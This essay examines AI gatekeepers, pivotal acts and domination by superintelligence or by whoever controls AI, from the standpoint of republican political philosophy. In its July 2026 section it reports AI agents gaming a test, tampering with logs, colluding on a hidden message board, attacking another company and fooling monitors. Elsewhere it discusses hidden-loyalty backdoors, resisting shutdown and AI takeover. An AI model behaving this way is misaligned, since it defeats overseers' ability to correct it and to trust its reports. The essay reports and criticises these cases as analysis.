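Some technologies would let one actor change the whole planet, and republicans have already discussed one of them, solar geoengineering. Aircraft could release fine particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight into space and cool the earth within months. This may be cheap enough for a medium-sized country or a rich foundation to do alone.

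### Who may cool the planet?

Patrick Taylor Smith objected to relying on this technology in 2012, a year before he argued that present people dominate later generations through climate change. If we cool the planet and keep burning coal, our descendants will have to keep spraying or face very rapid warming. Smith thought we would dominate them by putting them in this position, even if they lived decently, because that would only be a lucky result of how we used our power. He allowed limited, temporary use that made it easier to cut emissions, if we could be reasonably confident it would not become permanent.

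The victims of climate change might have a better claim to use the technology. Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, imagines Oceania, a moderately wealthy island nation that the rising sea is about to destroy. International action will come too late, so Oceania starts spraying. Smith rejects self-defence as a justification. Some of the emissions that threaten the island are plausibly justified, because they come from people escaping dire poverty. The spraying would probably also disrupt rainfall, mainly in Africa and Asia, where many of these people live. Smith compares the spraying to escaping a murderous gangster by tricking him into attacking someone else.

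Smith thinks Oceania might have a better case as a revolutionary. For him, a revolution violates some people's legitimate claims in order to change an unjust order that nobody can reform by rightful means. The revolutionaries must sincerely and publicly aim to end the domination itself, because merely escaping its effects would leave the powerful with as much power as before. They must give the people who will bear the costs a real part in the decisions, and sacrifice some of their own interests. They must also succeed. Smith doesn't think a good chance of success is enough, because the victims have done nothing to forfeit their rights and a failed attempt doesn't compensate them. Until the revolution succeeds, people who resist it do no wrong.

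Oceania therefore may not act alone, even if it is a model democracy, because the people its spraying would harm live elsewhere and have no vote in Oceania.

Nobody can check the success condition beforehand, which is also the drawback of Machiavelli's excuse for founders. Smith accepts this as a moral risk that revolutionaries take on. The leverage Oceania would gain is more troubling. Once the spraying has begun, Oceania can threaten to stop and let temperatures jump, which gives the big emitters a strong reason to negotiate. Smith counts this as a fairer balance of power. But a sudden jump would hurt poor countries at least as much as rich ones, so poor countries would also depend on Oceania's goodwill unless the whole coalition controlled the decision to stop.

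Smith adds in a later outline, *Who May Geoengineer II*, that the countries with the strongest permission to use the technology, such as the Marshall Islands, are the least able to. The rich countries that could use it have the weakest permission, because they have benefited most from burning fossil fuels. Poor countries might delegate the job, as Estonia relies on NATO for its defence. But they would need "substantive control" over the delegate, and Smith doubts that the Marshall Islands could control the European Union or SpaceX.

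Similarly, in AI, the companies best able to halt everyone else's projects are those that have built the most advanced systems, and most of the people who need protection have no laboratory. A gatekeeper could say it was acting on their behalf, but by Smith's test those people would have to be able to control it.

### Bostrom's urn

Oceania faces a harm that is already under way, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered dangers from inventions that nobody has made yet. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom's best-known example is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a few ordinary materials.

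Bostrom argues that such an invention would almost certainly devastate a world like ours. The police can't watch everyone closely enough to prevent every attack, no authority can reliably restrain states, and among billions of people a few would want to use the weapon. Some technologies may therefore require extremely thorough preventive policing, effective global governance, or both. As an example of such policing, he describes a world in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, while software and officials look for signs that someone is building the weapon.

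He concedes that this system could strengthen a tyrant and that global governance brings its own risk of lasting oppression. He presents his hypothesis as one reason for such measures and says other reasons may outweigh it.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with which powers must exist somewhere. A republican can accept much of his argument and still ask who would control those powers. But his argument does raise a problem about timing. Only a few organisations can now train the most advanced AI, so a regulator could concentrate on a few large sites. As methods improve, building a system of any given ability gets cheaper, and a regulator would have to watch more and more people. Defenders of early control conclude that waiting leads to a more intrusive regime. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that an unaccountable actor should do so.

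### What a pivotal act requires

In AI, the idea of one decisive action goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On the website Arbital, he defined a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", as quoted in the post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Its author started hearing the term in 2020, saw it spread after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and thinks most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

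Supporters of the idea argue that if a careful team builds an AI far more capable than people, and it does what the team intends, less careful teams will probably build something equally powerful soon afterwards. It takes only one of them to cause a disaster, and the careful team cannot remove this danger by behaving well. The team therefore has to use its AI to ensure that nobody can build a dangerous system until people know how to build a safe one.

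Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act covers more than shutting down other AI projects. In one of his examples, an AI copies fifty researchers into a computer and runs them ten thousand times faster. They would gain a huge lead in working out how to make AI safe, but this would not in itself stop anyone else. In the debate about control, however, the term usually means that one team shuts down all the other projects.

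A single raid would only delay dangerous AI. To keep it from being built, the actor would have to find out who was trying to build it anywhere in the world, and be able to stop them even if they were a powerful state. It would also have to guard its own system, since whoever stole it would gain the same position. And somebody would have to decide when the ban ended and who could build what after that.

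A separate body could make this last decision and leave the gatekeeper to enforce it, as a police force would. But an actor that can overrule every state can also overrule that body, unless the body has some power over it, as the Roman Senate had over a dictator.

### Soares on handing back control

In 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, answered the complaint that a small group shouldn't have so much control over the future. He agreed with much of it, and said that ideally a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of advanced AI. Since none exists, he argued, the job falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. He also doubted that a committee would do the job well. Machiavelli held roughly the same view about writing constitutions.

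Soares wants the group to end the immediate danger and then let a process that allows people's moral views to develop decide what the future should be like. The group would keep its own opinions out of that decision. He thinks fixing our morals for all time would be just as tragic as if the ancient Romans had fixed theirs. Once the danger was over, humanity could take as long as it needed.

He has several reasons for expecting the group to hand over its power. The serious researchers he knows already want to avoid imposing their own views. A team that managed to make AI safe would have shown unusual competence and sanity. Most people would also do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and a sane team would probably realise this. He says it should not matter who does the job if they do it properly.

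Nearly all of these are reasons to expect the master to be kind. If the group thought the danger remained and everyone else thought it had passed, everyone else could only wait. Who does the job may not matter to how the future turns out, but people living under the group would care very much whether anyone could hold it to its promise. Soares also advises against making lasting decisions until the danger is over, but a ban on everyone else's projects would have lasting effects, since it would determine which companies and countries were ahead when it ended.

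Soares's plan would be much better if the handover didn't depend on the group. The group could announce what would end its mandate, and give several governments that distrust each other the means to disable its system. But it would have to do both before it acted, when telling anyone might ruin the plan. This need for secrecy makes a pivotal act very hard to put under anyone's control.

Some people are willing to accept a permanent monopoly, arguing that advanced AI could make goods so cheap that a few moderately generous people among the rulers could keep everyone else in comfort at almost no cost. This may be true, and it would matter a great deal for people's welfare, but everyone else would depend on support that the rulers could withdraw.

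### Critch's case against planning it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects even to planning a pivotal act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he describes people who believe, jokingly or seriously, that a team with a safe and generally capable AI should forcibly, if perhaps nonviolently, shut down all other AI projects. He finds their arguments flawed and thinks the conclusion harms the institutions that adopt it.

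A laboratory's plan to shut down its rivals could make the AI race more dangerous long before anyone carries it out. Rivals who know about the plan have reason to work faster and to hide what they are doing, and governments have reason to treat the laboratory as a threat. Its own employees may wonder what else their colleagues would be willing to take over. Anyone estimating expected domination should count these effects against having the plan.

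In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests looking for ways for many people and institutions to move the world onto a safer path together. He admits that coordinating them takes more effort, but thinks this approach may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks than a single act.

Some defenders of pivotal acts liked the idea of a process and objected only to the suggestion to avoid the concept of a pivotal act. Other critics wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to look for a heroic deed, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways. The choice between a process and a single act depends heavily on how much time there is. If a dangerous system is five years away, a process has a reasonable chance of working and a single act would be reckless. With only five weeks, a process may be too slow, but there would also hardly be time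 to set up a trustworthy handover.

Republicans have their own reason to prefer a process, since the participants can check one another. But a process can also lead to domination. The United States and China could agree to forbid everyone else from building advanced AI, which would leave Brazilians subject to two powers instead of one.

### The man with the last gun

There is also a republican argument for a gatekeeper that starts from gun control. In a 2018 paper on mutual domination, Andreas Schmidt argued that people can dominate each other even when they are equally powerful. If everybody in a town carries a gun, nobody is master of the others in the usual sense, but each person is at the others' mercy. Removing the guns can therefore reduce domination, even though everyone loses a power.

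AI developers may end up in a similar position. If ten laboratories could each build a system able to overpower everyone, each laboratory would be at the mercy of the other nine, and the rest of humanity at the mercy of all ten. An actor that shut them down would remove ten unchecked powers, leaving only its own.

Whether that would be an improvement depends on what kind of power is left. In a town of a hundred armed people, each is exposed to 99 others, so there are 9,900 cases of one person having power over another. The power in each case is slight, because anyone who starts shooting is likely to be shot. If each case scores 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is 198. If one man collects everyone else's guns, keeps his own and answers to nobody, only 99 cases remain, but his power in each is complete, so the total is 99. If instead a police force controlled by courts and an elected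 council collects all the guns, and its power over each of the hundred people scores 0.05, the total is 5.

On these invented figures, the man with the last gun has halved the domination in the town. If the armed neighbours' power had scored 0.005, he would have doubled it, and nobody could measure power that finely. Many slight powers can also outweigh one complete power when they are added together. A republican who asks whether people can look each other in the eye may refuse to add powers up this way, because the townspeople might have been able to look each other in the eye when they were all armed, but could hardly look him in the eye now. On both sets of figures, the police force leaves far less domination than either alternative.

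Schmidt's reasoning supports gun control by a democratic state, which answers through elections and the courts to the citizens it disarms. The main weakness of the analogy with AI is that a gatekeeper that had taken control by itself would lack this accountability, which would make it much more like the man with the last gun.

AI also differs from guns in that much of its danger is that a system won't do what its makers want, while a gun mostly does what its owner wants. A laboratory that might cause a catastrophe by accident still decides how much risk everyone else will run, without asking them, even though it doesn't control the outcome. That seems close enough to domination for the argument to still apply. The timing is a bigger problem. The townspeople already have their guns, but no laboratory yet has a system that could overpower everyone, so a gatekeeper that acted now would replace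 several possible dominations with an actual one.

The argument fails on Smith's account of domination, which holds that one agent dominates another only if it has superior power. Equally armed neighbours therefore don't dominate each other, and neither do ten evenly matched laboratories. A gatekeeper would introduce domination among them. But all ten would still have superior power over people who have no laboratory, which is nearly everyone, so the disagreement between Schmidt and Smith matters less for AI than for guns.

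### A company that slows itself down

An AI company can also halt its own work. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

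The delay gives Anthropic no power over anyone else. Its competitors can train whatever they like in the meantime, so nobody becomes less free. For the same reason, the delay does little about the danger that a pivotal act would address, which comes from other people's projects.

It also leaves the public dependent on Anthropic's decisions. The company can resume when it chooses, and until then outsiders can't easily tell what it is doing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such an egregious deception. People who rely on a company's self-restraint are in much the same position as the employees in Pettit's example, who could speak freely only as long as their boss was willing.

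A third reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why a company might slow down but not stop. If it thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it builds AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, it will expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The argument holds with those numbers, but any laboratory that trusts itself more than its rivals can make it, and so can any would-be gatekeeper.

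In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He outlines laws for the whole industry rather than proposing that Anthropic stop the others itself. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that these laws would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. They would also block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. These proposals are much closer to Critch's process than to a pivotal act.

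Critics of Anthropic's earlier promises had asked for something more binding. After the company temporarily slowed down in the late summer of 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions. Later in September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside the company.

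In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't want him to set the pace. Karpf points out that supervisors work inside banks too, but only because the government requires it. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who complains that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". This is a republican complaint, because a company that can dismiss its inspectors at will is still unchecked, however honest the inspectors are.

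Amodei's November proposals partly answer it, since a company could not dismiss evaluators it was legally required to admit. Karpf also warns against letting the AI industry shape its own regulation, and this worry remains. If legislators took their rules from the companies they regulate, those companies would keep much of the power the rules were supposed to check.

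## Living under a superintelligence, kind or hostile

A gatekeeper would defend its power by pointing to the danger of what other people might build. Many AI researchers hope to remove that danger by making sure any superintelligence is friendly. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that if we were lucky the machines might "decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a disaster however friendly the machines were, because they would still own us.

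### The pets of a kind owner

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates Sparrow's argument before attacking one of its premises. With Sparrow's answers to the obvious objections added, it goes roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free, and nobody is free while another agent has unchecked power to interfere in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in almost anything people do. If it is friendly, it merely doesn't want to.
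3. It might interfere only when that was good for us. But a dictator who does the same is still a dictator.
4. It might ask us what we want and then carry it out. But the final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and we should not want one to exist.

The fourth step is the most questionable, because it assumes that people could not keep control by some cleverer means. But most people who work on making AI friendly already accept this assumption. If they thought they could reliably switch a superintelligence off, they would worry much less about its attitude to us.

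Sparrow considers whether engineers could build a machine that was incapable of wanting to harm us. He doubts that anyone could do this with a superintelligence, and he isn't sure the machine would still be an agent. He also thinks it would be dangerous to fix a machine's idea of our interests permanently, because the idea might be wrong. Luck answers the doubt about agency by noting that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. That seems right, but a republican will also ask who controls the limit on what the machine can want. If people can inspect and change it, the machine is like Ulysses's sailors, who act on his instructions. If they can't, they are relying on the machine's good character, and making that character permanent doesn't help much.

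Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that people might in some circumstances have reason to accept life as pets, but he thinks they should see it as a threat rather than a promise. He mentions the prohibition of chemical and biological weapons under international law as a model for a halt.

Sparrow doesn't say who would enforce the halt or what powers they would need. Governments could agree on a ban and enforce it together, though some might refuse to join, or cheat. A gatekeeper could enforce a ban more thoroughly, but it would be a well-meaning agent that nobody could remove, which is what Sparrow objects to in a friendly machine. Someone who treats non-domination as a goal could still prefer the gatekeeper as the smaller evil, but they would need a reason beyond Sparrow's argument.

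### Would the same argument condemn God?

Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly even though a crash would kill them, because the flight will probably go well. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they would stay home whatever the odds of a crash. If Sparrow is right that even the best outcome of building a superintelligence is bad, we can likewise decide against building one without knowing the odds of something worse.

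Luck then applies the same argument to God. Following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, he defines God minimally as an agent who can do anything, knows everything and is free from irrational influences, and who is therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in our choices at will, and we could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people will find this hard to accept, and that we should give up the premise that we ought to want to be as free as possible.

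A republican could accept the conclusion about God. The cases also differ, because Swinburne derives God's goodness from God's other qualities, whereas a machine's friendliness would depend on whether its makers had succeeded at a difficult task. People must also decide whether to build such a machine, a choice they don't face with God.

Luck describes two futures to show that domination can be good. In both, a superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and they become decadent and fearful. They decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the machine is able to act against human interests and stops the attacks. The second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity.

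The example is persuasive, but it doesn't count against every republican. In the first future, some people dominate or destroy everyone else, so someone who wants as little domination as possible would also choose the second. A Kantian could also approve of stopping the attack, because the attackers had no right to make it. The two would disagree about whether the machine should have unchecked power over people in the years before and after the attack.

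Luck says we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for an agent that would interfere only when interfering was right. He compares this to childhood. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. But children grow up, and until then courts and social workers can step in against a bad parent, whereas nobody could step in against a superintelligence. Luck also doesn't claim that adults need looking after as children do.

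In his closing section, he claims less than his title might suggest. He says that a friendly superintelligence might well be very bad, but not because it reduced our freedom, provided it was the right kind of agent. He isn't particularly confident that it would be that kind of agent.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, reply that his approach is "highly problematic" if we grasp how a superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. The second claim is easy to defend. If nobody understands the machine, nobody can tell whether it is the right kind of agent, and people would find out only after they had lost the power to do anything about it. The first claim is less obvious, but one reason might be that somebody would have to define the best amount of freedom for the machine, so people would live under that person's judgement as well as the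 machine's.

The research group Forethought has published an argument, which goes further than Luck's, that humanity should hand over its hardest decisions to AI systems that reflect well on philosophical questions, because they are more likely than people to get the important moral answers right. The reply to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans is that the default path disenfranchises far more beings, and more seriously. If this is right, a handover might reduce domination overall. But the systems people actually build would need to have this better moral judgment, and people might not be able to take the decisions back if the systems turned out to lack it.

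### When the ruler is far cleverer than its overseers

Republicans usually respond to a dangerous power by setting up controls on it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) asks whether they could do this with a superintelligence. Rost imagines one with a modest public job, such as checking that states keep to a treaty. A constitution limits it to that job, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes it sincerely tries to do what it is supposed to do.

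He compares it with a central bank. Legislators are worse at monetary policy than central bankers are, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a different one. These checks are fairly independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, the legislature can still replace its leaders. But they all depend on the overseers being able to judge the bank's work for themselves. If the agent is so far ahead of its overseers that they can't judge its reasons, results or answers, all the checks weaken together.

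When an institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to restructure its oversight, narrow its mandate or replace its officials. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from the gap in ability between a superintelligence and humans rather than from the institution's design. A legal right to override the machine is not enough if the machine could stop anyone from using it.

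There would also be constant pressure to loosen the limits on the superintelligence's job. Parliaments that saw it do well might vote to give it more work, and each vote would be democratic. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate with good results and receive permission afterwards. Since most public problems are connected, it would often be unclear where its job ended.

Rost anticipates the objection that it is unfair to judge a superhuman ruler by standards that philosophers wrote for human ones. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them. He also accepts that the theory may be at fault for some of the failures, because philosophers never had to work out what contesting a decision means when one side can't follow the other's reasoning.

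He may be too pessimistic about what overseers need. People can dismiss a surgeon without understanding surgery, and they could shut down a machine without understanding it if they controlled its electricity. But they would have to know when to do it, and they would have to stop a machine that could outwit them from finding another power supply. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down. According to Rost, a superintelligence might cooperate because its makers gave it the right values, or because its own reasoning led it to. Republicans would say that people were relying on its goodwill in either case. They would need it to be unable to resist, but the worry in this debate is about a superintelligence that people can't always overpower.

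Rost suggests that several superintelligences with different aims might check one another. Bales similarly allows that systems that cared about people might build safeguards against those that didn't. This could work better than relying on a single machine, since each would have the others to fear. But people would be safe only as long as the machines stayed opposed to one another, which people would have no way to ensure.

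### Can a machine be a master?

All this assumes that a machine can dominate someone, and republicans say that only agents can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where algorithms assign the work, cut the hours of people who fall behind and sometimes dismiss them, and where the workers typically can't contest any of this. Republicans usually reply that in such cases agents dominate through systems. On this view, the company that runs the algorithm is the master, and the remedy is to control the company.

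Maas's *Making Sense of Digital Domination* also starts from Pettit's account but argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems already dominate citizens, because people increasingly depend on them to exercise their basic liberties. For today's systems, this disagreement about who the master is may not matter much in practice, since nearly all of them have an owner whom a government can regulate. A misaligned superintelligence would have escaped its owner's control, so the only possible master would be the superintelligence itself.

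A superintelligence would probably count as a master under Pettit's test for agency, which doesn't require a machine to be very inventive. In his 2026 paper, he distinguishes agents that make new plans as they go, such as a town council, from agents that only carry out plans they already have, such as the lifeguards the council hires, who have a fixed set of responses for swimmers in trouble. Both kinds can dominate, and the lifeguards would do so if they had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

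Pettit adds that a dominator must know about its power, because someone who doesn't know they have the means to interfere is not, strictly speaking, able to interfere. A program that doesn't know it could shut down a hospital is therefore dangerous, but it isn't a dominator. A superintelligence would presumably discover its power and so meet this condition.

Some philosophers would still deny that a machine can have goals in the relevant sense. On one view, an agent has to "give a damn" about what happens, which takes a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that future systems might meet this condition, and that a weaker kind of goal-seeking may be enough to cause the harms people fear. For a republican, the practical test is whether people would have reason to be careful around the machine because of what it might decide to do, and with a superintelligence they clearly would.

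Niko Kolodny's rival to the republican view leads to a very different answer. He thinks the central complaint is subordination, or ranking below another person. Someone can be subordinate because they are in another's power, have less influence over third parties, or receive less respect for no good reason. As Pettit explains, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand in this relation, so someone can rank below the people who run a company but not below the company itself. Presumably, nobody could rank below a machine either.

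On Kolodny's view, then, a human gatekeeper could wrong people in a way that a superintelligence could not. He thinks this wrong is less serious if people can easily escape the relationship, and that officials avoid it if, among other things, they must answer to the public and everyone has an equal chance to influence them. A gatekeeper that had taken control by itself would meet few of these conditions.

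Pettit points out that attitudes can also undo subordination. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband, Torvald, has power over her by law and custom. If Torvald were entirely well disposed to her and regretted having this power, she would no longer be subordinate to him, but he would still dominate her. A gatekeeper could also regret its power, but it could hardly refrain from using it, since it would have to stop other people's projects.

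Suppose a gatekeeper felt guilty about ranking above everyone else and gave all its powers to a machine that nobody could switch off. People would no longer be subordinate to the gatekeeper, but they would have even less chance of resisting than before. Kolodny says that being in the power of something alien is also objectionable, though he considers subordination the more serious complaint. Domination seems a more useful idea than subordination for deciding what to fear from AI, because it applies to both people and machines.

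### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task in their test, ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

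OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR figures reproduced in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. At least one agent judged the operation malicious and kept out of it, but this didn't stop the others.

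The republican answer to Simpson relied on how hard it is for separate people to find each other and agree on a plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett calls groups that have solved this problem, or are about to, "latent teams". The agents became a team within days, under conditions designed to keep them apart, so it may be a mistake to treat a large number of AI agents as harmless because each one is weak.

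The agents were trying to beat a test, and there is no sign that they were seeking power over anyone. This fits METR's (2026) report on the period before the break-in, which found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them.

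Some people expect worse. They argue, as Bales explains, that money and other kinds of power help with almost any goal, so AI systems that pursue goals may well try to gain power. Nobody has solved the technical problem of making sure that those goals include respect for people. The July agents gained a little power through their message board, which helped them work together on beating the test. The claim that AI systems will go on to seize power over people is still a forecast.

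### Would an AI with great power use it against people?

Bales (2024) assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems would gain a great deal of power and would not care about human flourishing. He distinguished three kinds of loss that people might then suffer. AI systems might dominate them. AI systems might also leave them unable to build decent lives, which he calls incapacitation. Or humanity might lose its influence over the course of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement.

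He agrees with Sparrow that the first would probably follow if domination means only having the power. He is much less sure that AI systems would use it, and gives three main reasons.

The first is that AI systems might have no motive to control people. A weak system couldn't do it, and a very strong one might not need people's labour or be threatened by their resistance. Only systems in between would gain much from control, and such systems may never exist.

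Force might also be a bad strategy. People would fight back with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled, and some of the other systems might side with them. A system that wanted people's labour or good behaviour might do better by paying for it, as countries often do better by trading than by going to war.

Finally, the more extreme losses depend on the systems' goals. A trading program whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a reason to seek all of civilisation's resources, while one whose goal is only to give good advice on a single trade in the next minute has almost none. Bales thinks it is an open question which kind of goal AI systems will have, but he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

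These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover must end in total disempowerment, but they are not equally strong. As Bales recognises, a system with no use for people could still take land and resources they need. He also mentions that many systems with narrow goals might together behave like one system with a broad goal, but he sets this possibility aside. That has been harder to do since July 2026, when hundreds of agents whose only aim was to pass a test attacked another company's computers.

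The doubts also matter less to a republican than to other people. If a superintelligence could overpower everyone but preferred to trade with them, they might live very well, and anyone who defines freedom as the absence of interference would have little to complain about. A republican would say that they still had a master, even if it found trading with them more advantageous than overpowering them.

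## The race winner and the authoritarian state

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could also make its owner everyone else's master. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and relies on people who agree to spy and fight for him. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, but the KGB's special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Advanced AI might let a ruler spy and fight without depending on people who can refuse.

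### Why a coup has needed so many people

Coup plotters have the same problem as Lovett and Pettit's neighbours, who can't attack the jogger until they have found each other. They need to convince many officers, any of whom could report them, and an officer who joins when the others don't may go to prison or be shot.

A plotter with enough AI would not have to convince anyone to cooperate. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be only a year or two away. It could do the work of a civil service, a general staff and, with enough drones, an army.

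### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how such a coup might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought. They thought a very small group, or even one person, could carry it out in an established democracy.

The most straightforward route is for a head of government or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Much of this could happen openly and lawfully, one department at a time, because the systems would be cheaper and better than the people they replaced. By the time he gave an illegal order, there might be nobody left to refuse it.

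Another route is a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could train a system to serve them secretly and still pass every safety test. The army and the government would then install it themselves. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without anyone adding it again.

The last is exclusive access. People in charge of the leading project could keep its best system for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, break into computers and win people over, until they were strong enough to take control. A race winner would be in this position almost by definition, and so would a gatekeeper that had won the race. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. Amodei recognises the danger, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling it "somewhat awkward"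 for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

For a republican, the harm begins before any coup, because someone who knows they could take over tomorrow already has everyone in their power. A chief executive would have this power if the company's AI systems were secretly loyal to them, even if the public had no idea. People might happily look the executive in the eye, but they would still have good reason for fear, which is the criterion in Pettit's test.

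Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to court orders. He would ban their use inside the United States. He also thinks that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as good as the government's.

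These measures would restore some of the friction that human soldiers and officials provide. They would have to be in place early, since an off switch is useless once the person it is meant to stop can disable it. Buying from several suppliers is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because Amodei has noted that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, so their systems may all fail in the same way at the same time.

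### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that need disappears, and institutions may drift away from what people want even if nobody intends it.

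About 55 per cent of economic output now goes to workers as pay. If that share fell to 5 per cent and governments raised nearly all their revenue from companies that ran AI systems, strikes would do little damage and a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Governments that depend on oil revenue are already in a similar position, and many have a poor record of listening to their citizens. The companies could also spend their money on lobbying and persuasive AI, which would make it harder for voters to tax or regulate them. Each step towards this outcome might look sensible to the people taking it, because a company that insisted on human staff would lose business to competitors that used AI.

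One objection is that people would still have votes, and could vote for higher taxes on AI companies and an income for everyone. This might work for a long time. But Amodei, among others, thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. A vote is worth less if the losing side can ignore the result and manage without the people who won.

A well-designed AI would probably see the problem coming and warn its owners, but they might still be unable to do much about it. In the same way, a fishing crew may know that the sea is running out of fish and keep fishing because the other boats will.

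The argument is awkward for republicans because only agents can dominate, and a drift that nobody directs is not an agent. They could answer that the drift creates dominators. Workers with no other way to earn a living depend on whoever controls the machines, which raises *d*, the dependence in Lovett's definition. At the extreme they would be like Cotton's farmer, with nothing to offer and no way to threaten anyone. Neither a ban on coups nor a gatekeeper that stopped dangerous AI projects but let the rest of the economy replace its workers would help them.

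### What AI adds to an authoritarian state

The rulers of an authoritarian state already hold power, so AI would mainly make their repression cheaper and more thorough. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, roughly one for every sixty of the country's 16 million people, and the regime still fell. An AI system that could read every message and track every face would need no informers, and it could identify the organisers of a protest before it took place.

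There is some evidence that existing AI helps authoritarian states keep control. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. However, facial recognition is a long way from an AI that can run a state.

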